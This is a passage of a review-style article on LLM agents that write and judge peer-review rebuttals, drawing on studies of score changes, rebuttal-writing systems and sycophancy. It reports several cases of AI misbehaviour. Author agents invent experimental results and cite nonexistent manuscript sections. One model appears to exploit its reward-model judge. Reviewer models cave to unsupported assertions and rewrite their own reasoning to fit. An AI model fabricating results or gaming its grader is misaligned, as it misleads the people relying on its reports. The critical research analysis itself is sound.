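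### The anchoring experiment

Most scores don't change after a rebuttal, possibly because reviewers are anchored to their first judgement. Liu and colleagues tested this directly in the experiment with the frozen animation. Their 108 participants were PhD students or PhD holders with recent publications in computer science. In half-hour video calls, each participant reviewed the same invented paper about software that flags untrustworthy products in online shops.

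Of the 108 participants, 54 were randomly assigned to see the working figure from the start. The other 54 saw the frozen figure, submitted their scores, and then heard about a technical error. They reloaded the page, saw the real results and could revise their reviews. Because the error was not the authors' fault, participants had no reason to penalize the paper for it. They believed the study was about animated figures.

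The frozen-figure group first gave the paper an average score of 5.52 out of 10, then raised it to 5.91, compared with 6.04 in the other group. Liu and colleagues compared the groups by the probability that a randomly chosen score from the other group exceeds a revised score from the frozen-figure group, counting ties as half. This probability was 0.50, the value expected without anchoring (p = 0.61). The grade for the paper's evidence, which the figure affected most directly, rose from 1.91 to 2.39 out of 4, slightly above the other group's 2.35.

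After a clear correction, 15 of the 54 reviewers (28%) raised their overall score and the rest kept theirs. The averages still showed no sign of anchoring, so a low rate of change is weak evidence of anchoring, whether the reviewers are people or models.

The experiment doesn't rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than expected. The 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which leaves room for a moderate effect. Reviewers with little confidence in their own assessment ended at 5.62, against 6.15 for their counterparts, but there were only 13 of them in each group. The experiment also had no author arguing back and no colleague watching, either of which could make a reviewer defend a first opinion more stubbornly.

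### Why the conference records can't show causes

Liu and colleagues randomized who saw which figure, but in the conference records neither who received a rebuttal nor what it contained was random, so a rise in score after a rebuttal may have another cause. Reviewers see the other reviews at around the same time as the rebuttal, and they may reread the paper. Kargaran and colleagues found that many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release. If the website's timestamps are right, few of those reviewers can have been responding to a considered reply.

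*Rebutting Rebuttals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that at ACL 2018 scores changed in 8% of the reviews of papers without a rebuttal. Comparing these papers directly with the rest is misleading, because authors reply most often when their scores are in the middle of the scale, where reviewers also most often change them. Among papers with similar first scores, the article found no significant difference in score changes between those with a rebuttal and those without.

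A move towards other reviewers' scores is just as ambiguous. Suppose that a paper deserves a 6, and two reviewers give it a 6 while a third misreads a proof and gives it a 3. The third reviewer's score would move towards the others' average whether the reviewer found the mistake alone, learned of it from the rebuttal, or merely gave in to the majority. The herding trial at ICML 2020 is a reason not to assume that the reviewer gave in.

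This ambiguity helps explain why estimates of the rebuttal's importance differ so much. Kargaran and colleagues ranked papers by average score and found that nearly 20% of those in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards. They conclude that rebuttals probably helped about a fifth of accepted papers, but this is probably too high because it attributes every change of score to the rebuttal. Communications of the ACM estimates that about 1% of ACL submissions were accepted because of a rebuttal. It counts a rebuttal as effective only if at least one reviewer moved further from the initial average. The estimate is probably too low because this excludes cases where a lone reviewer corrects a misreading, which are perhaps the best reason to have rebuttals.

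Two other studies come closer to showing whether rebuttals cause score changes, but neither settles the question. *How Effective is Your Rebuttal?* estimates causal effects from ICLR data with a model of hidden variables, so its conclusions depend on assumptions about those variables. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews. Authors then wrote 6% longer rebuttals to these reviewers, and 31.7% of these reviewers edited at least one score, compared with 30.6% of the others. But the trial randomised the feedback, not the rebuttals. To measure the effect of a rebuttal, a conference would have to withhold or delay some rebuttals at random, and authors would probably object.

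### Patterns for a simulation to match

A simulation can still be compared with the human record, even where the causes are unknown:

- **Share of scores that change.** About 19% of ICLR scores changed in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Among reviewers who wrote back to the authors, the shares were about 37% and 42%.
- **Direction.** At ICLR, where authors could revise the paper, at least 93% of the changes in those two years were rises. At ACL 2018, where they couldn't, about half were.
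- **Typical size.** Most reviewers who change a score move it to the next one on the form, so a simulation should count steps as well as points.
- **Dependence on the first score.** Low scores rise more often than high ones, especially when the other reviewers' scores are higher. A simulation that raises every score by 0.3 points would match ICLR's average and still fail this test.

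## How the simulated author writes its response

How reviewer agents respond to a rebuttal depends partly on what the author agent can offer them, and author agents usually can't run experiments.

### What a reply can contain

Suppose a reviewer objects that a paper never compares its method with the strongest competitor. The author might point to something already in the paper, such as a comparison in the appendix that the reviewer missed, or offer new evidence, such as the result of running the comparison. The author might also promise to add the comparison later, or just assert that it is unnecessary.

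An author agent that can't run experiments can honestly point to parts of the paper, and anyone can check whether they contain what it claims. It can also offer new evidence that doesn't depend on an experiment, such as a mathematical derivation or an earlier publication. It can't honestly report the result of an experiment that nobody has run. It can promise changes, but the promise means little if nobody will revise the paper. A bare assertion gives the reviewer no new reason to believe it.

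Checking whether an author kept a promise to revise requires the revised paper. *AutoSupervision* (2026) has models audit authors' responses using the reviewers' criticisms and the manuscript before and after revision. A simulation that ends with the decision has no revised manuscript, so the simulated author's promises can't be checked this way.

### From one prompt to a plan

The simplest author agent, like the one in AgentReview, gets the paper and a review and writes its reply in one step. *HIKMA* (2025), a trial conference run largely by AI agents, used one prompt to revise each accepted paper and another to write a response letter matching every reviewer comment with a change in the manuscript. The letters couldn't affect the decision because the papers had already been accepted.

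Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)*, argue that a model working in one step overlooks relevant passages in long papers and writes replies that are generic, too conciliatory or too defensive. Their system splits a review into separate points and retrieves the 15 most relevant paragraphs of the paper for each. A model then proposes several lines of reply. Each argues either that the reviewer has misunderstood something or that the objection leaves the main contribution intact. The system scores each proposal $a$ against the $K$ retrieved paragraphs $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

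$$s(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} M\big(E(a), E(p_j)\big).$$

Here $E$ converts text into a vector, and $M$ is a small neural network trained to give high scores to proposals that the paper supports. The system follows the best proposal when confidence is high enough, which happens for about 62% of points. Otherwise, it replies without a plan.

Han and colleagues trained the network on human rebuttals that were followed by a higher score. In testing, it had to tell the human author's line of reply apart from five written by a model, and it was over 98% accurate. The test was probably easy, because the human author knew the paper and the model had not seen it. In use, all the lines of reply come from the model.

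The system can't plan to admit a weakness or run an experiment, although human authors often do both. Han and colleagues left these options out because models already concede too readily, and because promising an experiment could become a way to avoid answering. But this means the planner can only suggest ways to defend the paper, even when the reviewer is right. Reviewers in a simulation with this author agent would probably see more unjustified defences than they would from human authors.

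When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the replies, OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the system's replies over human ones in 61% of comparisons, and replies from a single prompt in 48%. A second judge, trained to predict reviewers' scores after the rebuttal, gave similar scores to the system's replies (5.78) and the human ones (5.72). It predicted the exact score 71% of the time, but repeating each reviewer's first score would have been right more often at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, so this judge's predictions deserve little weight.

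### Leaving gaps for missing results

*Paper2Rebuttal* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that may request experiments but not invent their results. The system first summarises the paper and splits the reviews into separate concerns. It merges concerns when two reviewers ask the same question in different words, but keeps requests for comparisons with different methods separate because they require different experiments. Another model call then checks for omissions.

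For each concern, the system finds the relevant parts of the paper's summary and replaces them with the full passages from the paper, leaving the rest summarised. If the paper doesn't have enough information to address the concern, the system searches for other publications and summarises the useful ones.

The system then writes a plan. If the paper already contains an answer, the plan sets out the argument and the passages that support it. If the reviewer wants a new experiment, the plan lists it as a task for the human author, and the draft reply has a placeholder where the result should go. The author can correct the plan before the system writes the reply.

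Ma and colleagues tested the system without human help on 106 exchanges about 20 ICLR papers. Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies from 0 to 5 on nine criteria. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, the average score rose from 3.48 for a single prompt to 4.05 for the full system. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 3.85 to 4.23. Specificity improved most with all four models tested, by up to 1.33 points.

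Evidence support remained the lowest of the nine grades with every model, between 3.23 and 3.42. This is unsurprising because the grading guide gives new experimental data as an example of strong evidence, and the system leaves experimental results blank.

Nine researchers also graded replies to 33 comments on their own recent submissions, without knowing which system had written each reply. With Gemini 3 Flash, their average grade for faithfulness and argumentation rose from 2.88 to 4.33 out of 5. On the same comments, the automatic judge's grade for argumentation rose only from 3.56 to 3.77. The two grades don't measure exactly the same thing, but authors can recognise an invented claim that looks plausible to a model because they know what they did in their research.

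### Knowing when the reviewer is wrong

An author has to decide whether a criticism is valid before replying to it. *Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) makes this a separate step. Its system predicts whether each segment of a review contains a mistake and, if so, what kind, such as misreading a claim or asking for something beyond the paper's scope. It then chooses one of 11 responses, such as contradicting the reviewer, conceding the point, showing where the paper already does what the reviewer wants, or promising to do it in the final version. The author can correct each choice before the system writes the reply.

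Khatri and Patwardhan compared four ways of writing replies to 185 segments from 13 reviews of four papers. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the replies and graded them, and the best possible grade was 1.

| How the system wrote the replies | Factual correctness | Consistency | Strength of refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole review | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| One prompt per segment | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
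| All the steps, with the model's own choices | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| All the steps, with the correct choices supplied | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The last row represents an author who always chooses the correct response. Its high grade for refutation is partly a result of the evaluation method. Annotators determined the correct response from the real authors' rebuttals, and the judge compared the strength of each refutation with those same rebuttals. A system that is told the real author contradicted the reviewer can more easily match that author's reply.

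The model's own choices were poor. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.53 for recognising flawed criticisms and 0.16 for choosing the response. Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. Still, an author agent that can't tell whether the reviewer is right will sometimes defend real flaws or concede points the paper got right. This also matters for systems such as DIAGPaper, which uses rebuttals to check whether criticisms are valid, according to a survey by Wu and colleagues.

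### Learning from real rebuttals

Training an author agent requires many real exchanges. *Re²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 19,926 submissions, 70,668 reviews and 53,818 rebuttals from 24 conferences and 21 workshops. It uses the last version of each paper from before the submission deadline. Many earlier data sets may contain revised papers, in which the authors have already fixed the problems the reviewers describe.

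Zhang and colleagues converted the discussions into conversations with alternating turns. They joined consecutive posts by the same person, removed reminders to silent reviewers, and inserted authors' general replies to all reviewers as background.

They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on this data. On discussions of 500 other papers, the average grade for overall quality rose from 6.94 to 7.35 out of 10 for Llama and from 6.86 to 7.23 for Qwen. These gains are modest, and the judge was the original Llama model. It also graded the reviewer's side of the conversation, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning produces better rebuttals.

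Fine-tuning also somewhat improved decision predictions. Before it, both models accepted every paper, which was right 60.2% of the time. Afterwards, Llama was right 63.2% of the time and Qwen 62.0%.

Training a model to imitate human authors can make its replies worse. He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on human rebuttals from Re². Human graders gave its replies an average of 6.75 out of 10, compared with 8.50 for the same model without this training. One reason, Ma and colleagues suggest, is that human replies contain experimental results specific to one paper, so a model trained on them learns to report such results without having any.

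### Training an author to persuade

He and colleagues call their system RebuttalAgent, as Ma and colleagues do theirs. He and colleagues' system first uses the review to infer the reviewer's state of mind, an ability psychologists call theory of mind: whether the reviewer leans towards acceptance, how friendly or dismissive they are, what worries them most and how well they know the subject. It also classifies each comment by topic and severity. It then writes a strategy for answering the comment, followed by the reply, using passages retrieved from the paper. Two reviewers with the same objection may therefore get different answers.

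He and colleagues built the training data from 70,000 reviewer comments in Re². Larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, wrote an analysis, a strategy and a new reply for each comment, with the real reply as a guide. Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate these. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote five answers to each comment, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward was

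$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{think}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{resp}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{div}}.$$

A program checks the format. The model from the first stage provides the other three scores, so the system is largely trained on its own judgement. $R_{\text{think}}$ rates the analysis and strategy, and $R_{\text{resp}}$ rates the reply's persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence. $R_{\text{div}}$ rewards replies that avoid stock phrases. Without it, the model began to follow a template of thanks, a numbered list of changes and an assurance that these fully addressed the concern.

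He and colleagues trained a judge, Rebuttal-RM, on over 102,000 examples to grade the replies on attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the grades for model-written replies in the training data. For human replies, He and colleagues counted those followed by a score rise as high quality and then graded them by hand. Rebuttal-RM averaged 0.81 across several measures of agreement with human graders, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4.1.

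But a reply can be wrong even if the reviewer raised their score after reading it. The reviewer may have believed a false claim, accepted a promise that the authors never kept, or followed the other reviewers. Low scores also rise more often than high ones, so a mediocre reply to a lone harsh reviewer was more likely to count as high quality than an excellent reply to an already satisfied reviewer. Grading by hand may have corrected some of these cases, but none of the four grades measures whether a reply is true. Rebuttal-RM also receives only the retrieved passages, so it can't check a reply against the whole paper.

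Rebuttal-RM gave RebuttalAgent an average score of 9.42 out of 10, OpenAI's o3 9.21 and the original Qwen3-8B 7.96. GPT-5 instead scored o3 higher than RebuttalAgent, 8.64 to 7.83.

He and colleagues also trained a version with Rebuttal-RM's grades as the reward. Rebuttal-RM gave it 9.45, about the same as the standard version, but human graders gave it an average of 8.96, compared with 9.57 for the standard version. The human test covered only 100 comments, but one would expect a drop like this if the model had learned to exploit Rebuttal-RM's weaknesses. The human graders used the same four criteria as Rebuttal-RM, so their grades don't measure whether the replies were true either.

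### How invented results get in

He and colleagues removed from the training data comments that asked for new experiments, so that the model wouldn't learn to fabricate results. One of their examples suggests that this wasn't enough. A reviewer asks how a paper defines its "canonical space" and whether the choice affects performance. RebuttalAgent replies that "we have conducted additional experiments" and that one sampling method led to slightly faster convergence. It also refers the reviewer to "Section X.Y" of the revised manuscript.

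RebuttalAgent can't run experiments or revise manuscripts, so unless the paper already contained the results in this reply, the model invented them. He et al. still present the reply as a success because the model identified the reviewer's wish for experimental support.

When a reviewer asks for an experiment, a report of its result is a likely continuation of the text, so the simulated author may invent one. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes the same problem in an agent that writes whole papers. The agent easily fabricated results when feedback called for new experiments. Explicitly telling it not to invent data didn't reliably stop it unless it also had enough real results to work with.

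A reviewer agent that sees only the text can't distinguish a plausible invented result from a real one. If it raises its score, it may be responding sensibly to false information. Experimenters therefore need to check the author agent's replies for invented results before they conclude that a reviewer agent gave in. They could forbid new results, but the replies would then be weaker than those of human authors.

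### The case for rebuttal tools

The designers of these tools mainly want to help human authors, who can check every claim and run the missing experiments. Authors often have only a few days to answer several long reviews and can easily overlook a question. In Ma and colleagues' study with nine researchers, the grade for responsiveness and coverage rose from 2.79 to 4.21 out of 5 with Gemini 3 Flash. Six researchers who tried DEFEND gave it an average of 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and effort, and 3.92 for the factual accuracy of the final reply.

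Clearer writing can also make the review more accurate. If a reviewer has missed a result in the appendix, a short reply pointing to it will probably work better than a long defence of the whole paper. He and colleagues see their system as guidance for inexperienced authors, who may know the answer to a criticism but not how to present it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes a wider shift from tools that only write fluent replies to tools that use evidence and involve the author.

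Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such tools could also produce persuasive but misleading replies, with exaggerated claims, invented results or unrealistic commitments. Their main safeguard is that the human author remains responsible for the final text. A fully automated simulation has no human author to fill in the placeholders or delete a false claim.

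## How a model reviewer's score moves after a rebuttal

After a rebuttal, some reviewer agents barely change their scores, while others raise almost all of them. The smallest shifts come from AgentReview, where the reviewers also discuss the paper with each other. Some of the largest come from an experiment in which the author's reply contained no new evidence.

Most studies report only the average score shift over many reviews. An average near zero can mean that no scores changed or that increases and decreases cancelled out.

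### AgentReview's averages

Jin and colleagues report average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, for panels of three reviewer agents. In every row below except the first, one reviewer has a special character and the other two are normal.

| Panel | Initial average | Final average | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three normal reviewers (baseline) | 5.053 | 5.110 | +0.057 |
| One responsible | 4.991 | 5.032 | +0.041 |
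| One irresponsible | 4.750 | 4.815 | +0.065 |
| One benign | 4.990 | 5.098 | +0.108 |
| One malicious | 4.421 | 4.368 | −0.053 |
| One knowledgeable | 5.004 | 5.052 | +0.048 |
| One unknowledgeable | 4.849 | 4.987 | +0.138 |

These are small changes. The baseline shift amounts to a net gain of one point for about every 18 reviews.

They also mix the effect of the rebuttal with the effect of the other reviewers. In the panel with a malicious reviewer, the overall average fell because the average of the two normal reviewers fell from 5.066 to 4.925, while the malicious reviewer's average rose from 3.130 to 3.254. The overall fall could be mistaken for the malicious reviewer becoming harsher after reading the rebuttal.

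Jin and colleagues reused the baseline reviews and rebuttals where they could, so the normal reviewers probably read much the same author replies as in the baseline, where scores rose slightly. The main difference was the malicious fellow reviewer, whose presence seems to have lowered the shift in the normal reviewers' scores by about 0.2 points, more than three times the whole baseline shift. The baseline shift could therefore combine a larger rise caused by the rebuttal with a fall caused by the discussion, or the other way round.

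The panel with an irresponsible reviewer has a similar pattern. Its overall average rose by 0.065 points, but the irresponsible reviewer's average rose by 0.28, from a low 4.139, while the normal reviewers' average fell by 0.04.

### Replies without new evidence

*When AI reviews science*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of the author's reply. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, 25 each from the orals, spotlights, posters and rejected papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 each reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 10. The models then received replies that responded confidently to their criticisms but offered no new evidence.

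Gemini's scores rose by 0.42 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT's by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). No score fell. The article gives the share of papers that gained as 81% in the text but 89% in the caption of the corresponding figure. With either figure, the average rise is small enough that many scores probably rose by only a fraction of a point.

Scores rose about as much for rejected papers as for orals. This makes it less likely that they rose mainly because the models were withdrawing mistaken criticisms. In that case, we would expect the better papers to gain more, because more of the criticisms of them should have been mistaken.

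Kargaran and colleagues found somewhat smaller average rises among human reviewers at ICLR than the models showed. The human rises came from a minority who each raised their scores by a full step or more on the form, while the models raised most scores a little. Human authors also often had new results to report, which these simulated rebuttals lacked.

### Recommendations instead of scores

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, found a similar move towards leniency in reviewers' recommendations. They used reviewer agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Each agent recommended rejection or one of several grades of acceptance. An author agent read all the reviews of a paper and wrote a single rebuttal, which answered the most severe criticisms, cleared up misunderstandings and sometimes proposed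 revisions, such as releasing code. Each reviewer could then respond once, without debating the other reviewers.

The table compares the recommendations of three reviewer types with ICLR's real decisions. The theorist stresses formal rigour, the pedagogical reviewer stresses clarity, and the empiricist stresses experiments.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers it recommended, before → after | Rejected papers it recommended, before → after |
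|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 76.0% → 88.0% | 31.6% → 55.5% |
| Pedagogical | 48.7% → 76.3% | 11.2% → 50.2% |
| Empiricist | 45.4% → 73.5% | 12.9% → 51.5% |

(Sahu and colleagues label the underlying figures as error rates, but the figures agree with the recall they report elsewhere only if they are rates of correct recommendations.)

Two of the three reviewers were too strict at first, recommending fewer than half of the papers ICLR accepted, so some movement towards acceptance was justified. But after the rebuttal, they moved further towards acceptance on the papers ICLR rejected than on those it accepted. The average of each reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers fell by between five and six percentage points.

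Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy and suggest that the models treat the rebuttals as if real people had written them, but they did not test this. The reviewers may also have credited the authors with revisions they had only proposed. That would be a different mistake, because a reviewer that reasons independently can still count promised revisions as results and recommend a bad paper.

### Making only the rebuttal worse

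If a model responds to the content of a rebuttal, a worse rebuttal should lead to a lower score. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, tested this with 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o damage each real rebuttal by making its tone hostile, adding typos and poor formatting, or removing substantive answers to major concerns. GPT-4o then acted as the area chair and gave the paper an overall score from 1 to 10, based on the same paper and reviews with either the original or the damaged rebuttal.

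The damaged rebuttals got higher scores, with a rise of 0.07 to 0.17 points depending on the kind of damage and the format of the chair's prompt. The rise was statistically significant in all nine combinations. In one case, the model identified the rebuttal as incomplete but didn't lower the score.

This result concerns a chair agent, so it isn't a score shift as defined above. Its advantage over AgentReview's comparisons is that only the rebuttal differs between the runs, so neither the other reviewers nor a second look at the paper can explain the difference in results.

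Li, Li and colleagues think scores probably rose after the rude or incomplete rebuttals because models give higher scores to text written by models. GPT-4o had rewritten those rebuttals, while humans had presumably written most of the originals, so the increase is weak evidence that models reward rudeness or omissions. The same explanation fits the other results, in which scores rose when GPT-4o made the papers themselves worse and when it inserted false criticisms into the reviews. A run in which GPT-4o rephrased the rebuttals without damaging them would test the explanation directly.

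If this is right, then in any simulation with an author agent, some of the rise in score after a rebuttal could be a response to the style of the agent's text. That part of the rise would disappear if a person made the same points in their own words.

The rebuttal also had a small effect compared with an explicit verdict. When GPT-4o changed a reviewer's conclusion to a strong rejection, the chair's score fell by as much as 1.65 points, though it hardly moved with one prompt format.

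### Why a follow-up persuades

A reviewer agent usually receives the rebuttal as a new message after it has written its review. Kim and Khashabi examined whether this arrangement affects a model's judgement when the arguments stay the same.

Kim and Khashabi used multiple-choice questions, because these have known answers, and drew 300 from each of five collections. One collection covers common sense, one logic, one medicine, and two a range of academic subjects. Eight models answered the questions and gave their reasoning: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, three of Meta's Llama models, and DeepSeek-V3. Kim and Khashabi then selected questions on which the tested model disagreed with another model. They aimed for the tested model to have been right in half of these cases, and whenever it had been wrong, the other model had been right.

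In one condition, the tested model received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from a user, then chose a final answer. In the other, it acted as a judge who saw the question and both answers at once and chose which was more accurate.

Seven of the eight models chose the other answer more often in follow-ups than in side-by-side judgements, although the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 chose it in 36.2% of follow-ups and 26.5% of side-by-side judgements, and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.0% and 56.5%. GPT-4o mini chose it less often in follow-ups (37.6%) than in side-by-side judgements (46.1%).

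Kim and Khashabi also varied the follow-up message. The averages over all eight models show how often a model gave up a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one:

| How the other answer was presented | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the model's own | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Follow-up with about half the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
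| Follow-up with the answer only, in neutral wording | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Casual follow-up asking if the model is sure | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual follow-up naming the point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Casual follow-up that just asserts the other answer | 75.7% | 92.9% |

In every row, models were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, so they were not agreeing blindly. The quality of the argument mattered too. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade both sides' reasoning in 319 cases. The other side's reasoning scored slightly higher on average when the tested model changed its answer, and the model's own reasoning scored higher when it didn't.

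Even so, the bare assertion persuaded models more often than a full argument did. The instructions may be part of the reason, since the neutral messages included a reminder to take the model's earlier analysis into account and the bare assertion did not. Kim and Khashabi's experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the confident tone.

Whether persuasion helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose it was right in a share $q$ of disputes. Let $F_c$ be the rate at which it gives up right answers and $F_i$ the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. Its accuracy then changes by

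$$(1-q)\,F_i - q\,F_c.$$

With $q = 0.5$, as in most of the experiment, a follow-up with full reasoning improves accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and a side-by-side judgement improves it by about 12. The gain from the follow-up disappears at $q = F_i/(F_i+F_c)$, or about 0.59. If the same rates held in peer review, and authors disputed right and wrong criticisms equally often, rebuttals would make a reviewer agent less accurate if it was right in more than 59% of disputes. The corresponding threshold is 0.55 for a bare assertion and 0.64 for a side-by-side judgement.

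These rates may not carry over to peer review, where scores can't be checked against an answer key. Models gave in most often on the common-sense questions, which also showed the smallest gain in accuracy. If that is because such questions are more open to interpretation, model reviewers could give in even more often when scoring papers. The models tested are also old, and the weaker ones tended to face stronger opponents.

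Kim and Khashabi noticed that when the models changed their answers, they seldom apologised and instead altered or discarded their original reasoning to fit the new answer. A reviewer agent that does this would produce a revised review in which the higher score looks well supported.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Jin and colleagues suggest that their reviewer agents are anchored to their first impressions, while Wang and colleagues conclude that theirs give in to pressure. A single model can do both. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) removed a model's first answer from its context and asked for its confidence again, which isn't possible with people because they can't forget an answer on request.

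In one study, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and resisted changing it. But they gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, in a way that doesn't fit Bayesian updating.

This could reconcile the two studies. A reviewer agent may stay close to its first score when it gets a mild reply that largely accepts its criticisms, but change its score too much when the author contradicts it. Kumaran and colleagues didn't study reviewing, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

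### Where in training the tendency arises

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference alignment, the training stage in which a model learns to produce the answers that people rate more highly. They reason that people like agreement, so the model learns to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three families of small models whose developers have published versions from each training stage.

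Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. It then learns to imitate example answers to instructions in supervised fine-tuning. Preference alignment follows, and some developers add a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

One of the three tests in the study resembles a rebuttal. The models answered mathematical and medical questions, and GPT-5.5 wrote objections to their answers, ranging from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. The table shows how often the models changed a right answer to a wrong one.

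| Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference alignment | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference alignment lowered the rate in two families and raised it slightly in the third. Models with only pre-training gave way most often, but their figures are less certain because they also produced many malformed answers. In the other two tests, which cover political and philosophical opinions and personal advice, fine-tuning usually increased sycophancy. Preference alignment increased it in four of the nine combinations of test and model, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

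Fine-tuning also does harm in the rebuttal test. SmolLM3 goes through an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Its rate was only 24.5% after that stage, and fine-tuning more than doubled it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should deal with sycophancy from the start of training, when they choose the data. Their evidence doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had been through preference alignment. Small models may also differ from the ones researchers use as reviewers. Still, the results make it doubtful that a reviewer agent gives in only because its developers trained it to please people.

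### Why the shifts differ so much in size

AgentReview's baseline shift is 0.057 points, and Wang and colleagues' shifts are roughly seven and eleven times as large. The two studies differ in several ways, and nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

The choice of model is one likely explanation. AgentReview used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and Kim and Khashabi's results show how much models can differ in their responses to the same kind of reply. Rerunning AgentReview with newer models would be straightforward. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) already built a reviewing system on AgentReview's procedure with DeepSeek-R1, though they used it mainly to compare human-written and model-written papers.

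AgentReview's author agent also tends to accept criticism and promise improvements, whereas Wang and colleagues' replies disputed the criticisms. In its rebuttal for *Image as Set of Points*, AgentReview's agent agreed that the method's gains were not substantial on every benchmark. A reviewer who reads that has good reason to keep the score, since the author has confirmed the objection. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because ReviewerToo's author agent also offers clarifications and revisions, and ReviewerToo's reviewers became much more lenient.

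The reviewers in ReviewerToo and in Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't discuss the paper with each other. In AgentReview, a reviewer inclined to raise a score also heard from two colleagues, who had usually given about a 5 and may have kept the reviewer from raising it. The drop in normal reviewers' scores when a colleague was malicious shows that such influence can be large enough to matter, but measuring it would require running AgentReview with the rebuttal and without the discussion.

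Prompts and scoring scales could also contribute. AgentReview's prompts may have encouraged reviewers who had scored a paper 5 to follow their co-reviewers, but not the author. And a model that can raise its score by half a point may do so after a reply that wouldn't have led it to add a whole point.

The choice of papers is a less likely cause. Three quarters of the papers Wang and colleagues used had been accepted, compared with a third of AgentReview's, but the rise was similar for accepted and rejected papers.

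Until someone separates these causes, AgentReview's small score shift is a weak reason to leave the author out of a simulation. Huang and colleagues left the author out, and their reviewers ran on a model related to the Gemini model that raised its scores in response to replies without evidence.

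## What happens when model reviewers discuss a paper

Reviewer agents usually agree more after a discussion than before it. In AgentReview, the average spread of the three scores for a paper fell from 0.224 to 0.163 points, or by 27.2%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to social influence, meaning pressure on reviewers to conform to what appears to be the majority view. But scores would also converge if the rebuttal resolved one reviewer's objection, if another reviewer made a good argument, or if reviewers gave different scores when the chair asked them again.

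### How far AgentReview's reviewers converge

Jin and colleagues don't say which scores their standard deviation covers. For the same baseline averages, two other tables in the article give much larger standard deviations, 0.623 before the discussion and 0.555 after it, a fall of only 11%. These probably cover all individual scores, so they include the differences between good and bad papers.

The smaller values only make sense as the standard deviation of the three scores for one paper, averaged over papers, and not as the standard deviation of papers' average scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.623, averages of three independent scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.36, or more if the reviewers agree at all about which papers are good. The panel with one malicious reviewer also fits this reading. Two reviewers who average 5.07 and one who averages 3.13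 would have a standard deviation of about 1.12 on a typical paper, close to the 1.181 that Jin and colleagues report.

A spread of 0.224 is very small. If reviewers give whole-number scores, it could mean that all three agreed on about 61% of papers and one differed by a single point on the rest. The same calculation gives about 72% agreement after the discussion, so the 27.2% fall could come from changes on only about one paper in ten.

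The spread within papers fell in every type of panel:

| Panel | Initial spread | Final spread | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three normal reviewers (baseline) | 0.224 | 0.163 | 27% |
| One responsible | 0.276 | 0.150 | 46% |
| One irresponsible | 0.645 | 0.434 | 33% |
| One benign | 0.281 | 0.211 | 25% |
| One malicious | 1.181 | 1.014 | 14% |
| One knowledgeable | 0.260 | 0.152 | 42% |
| One unknowledgeable | 0.479 | 0.220 | 54% |

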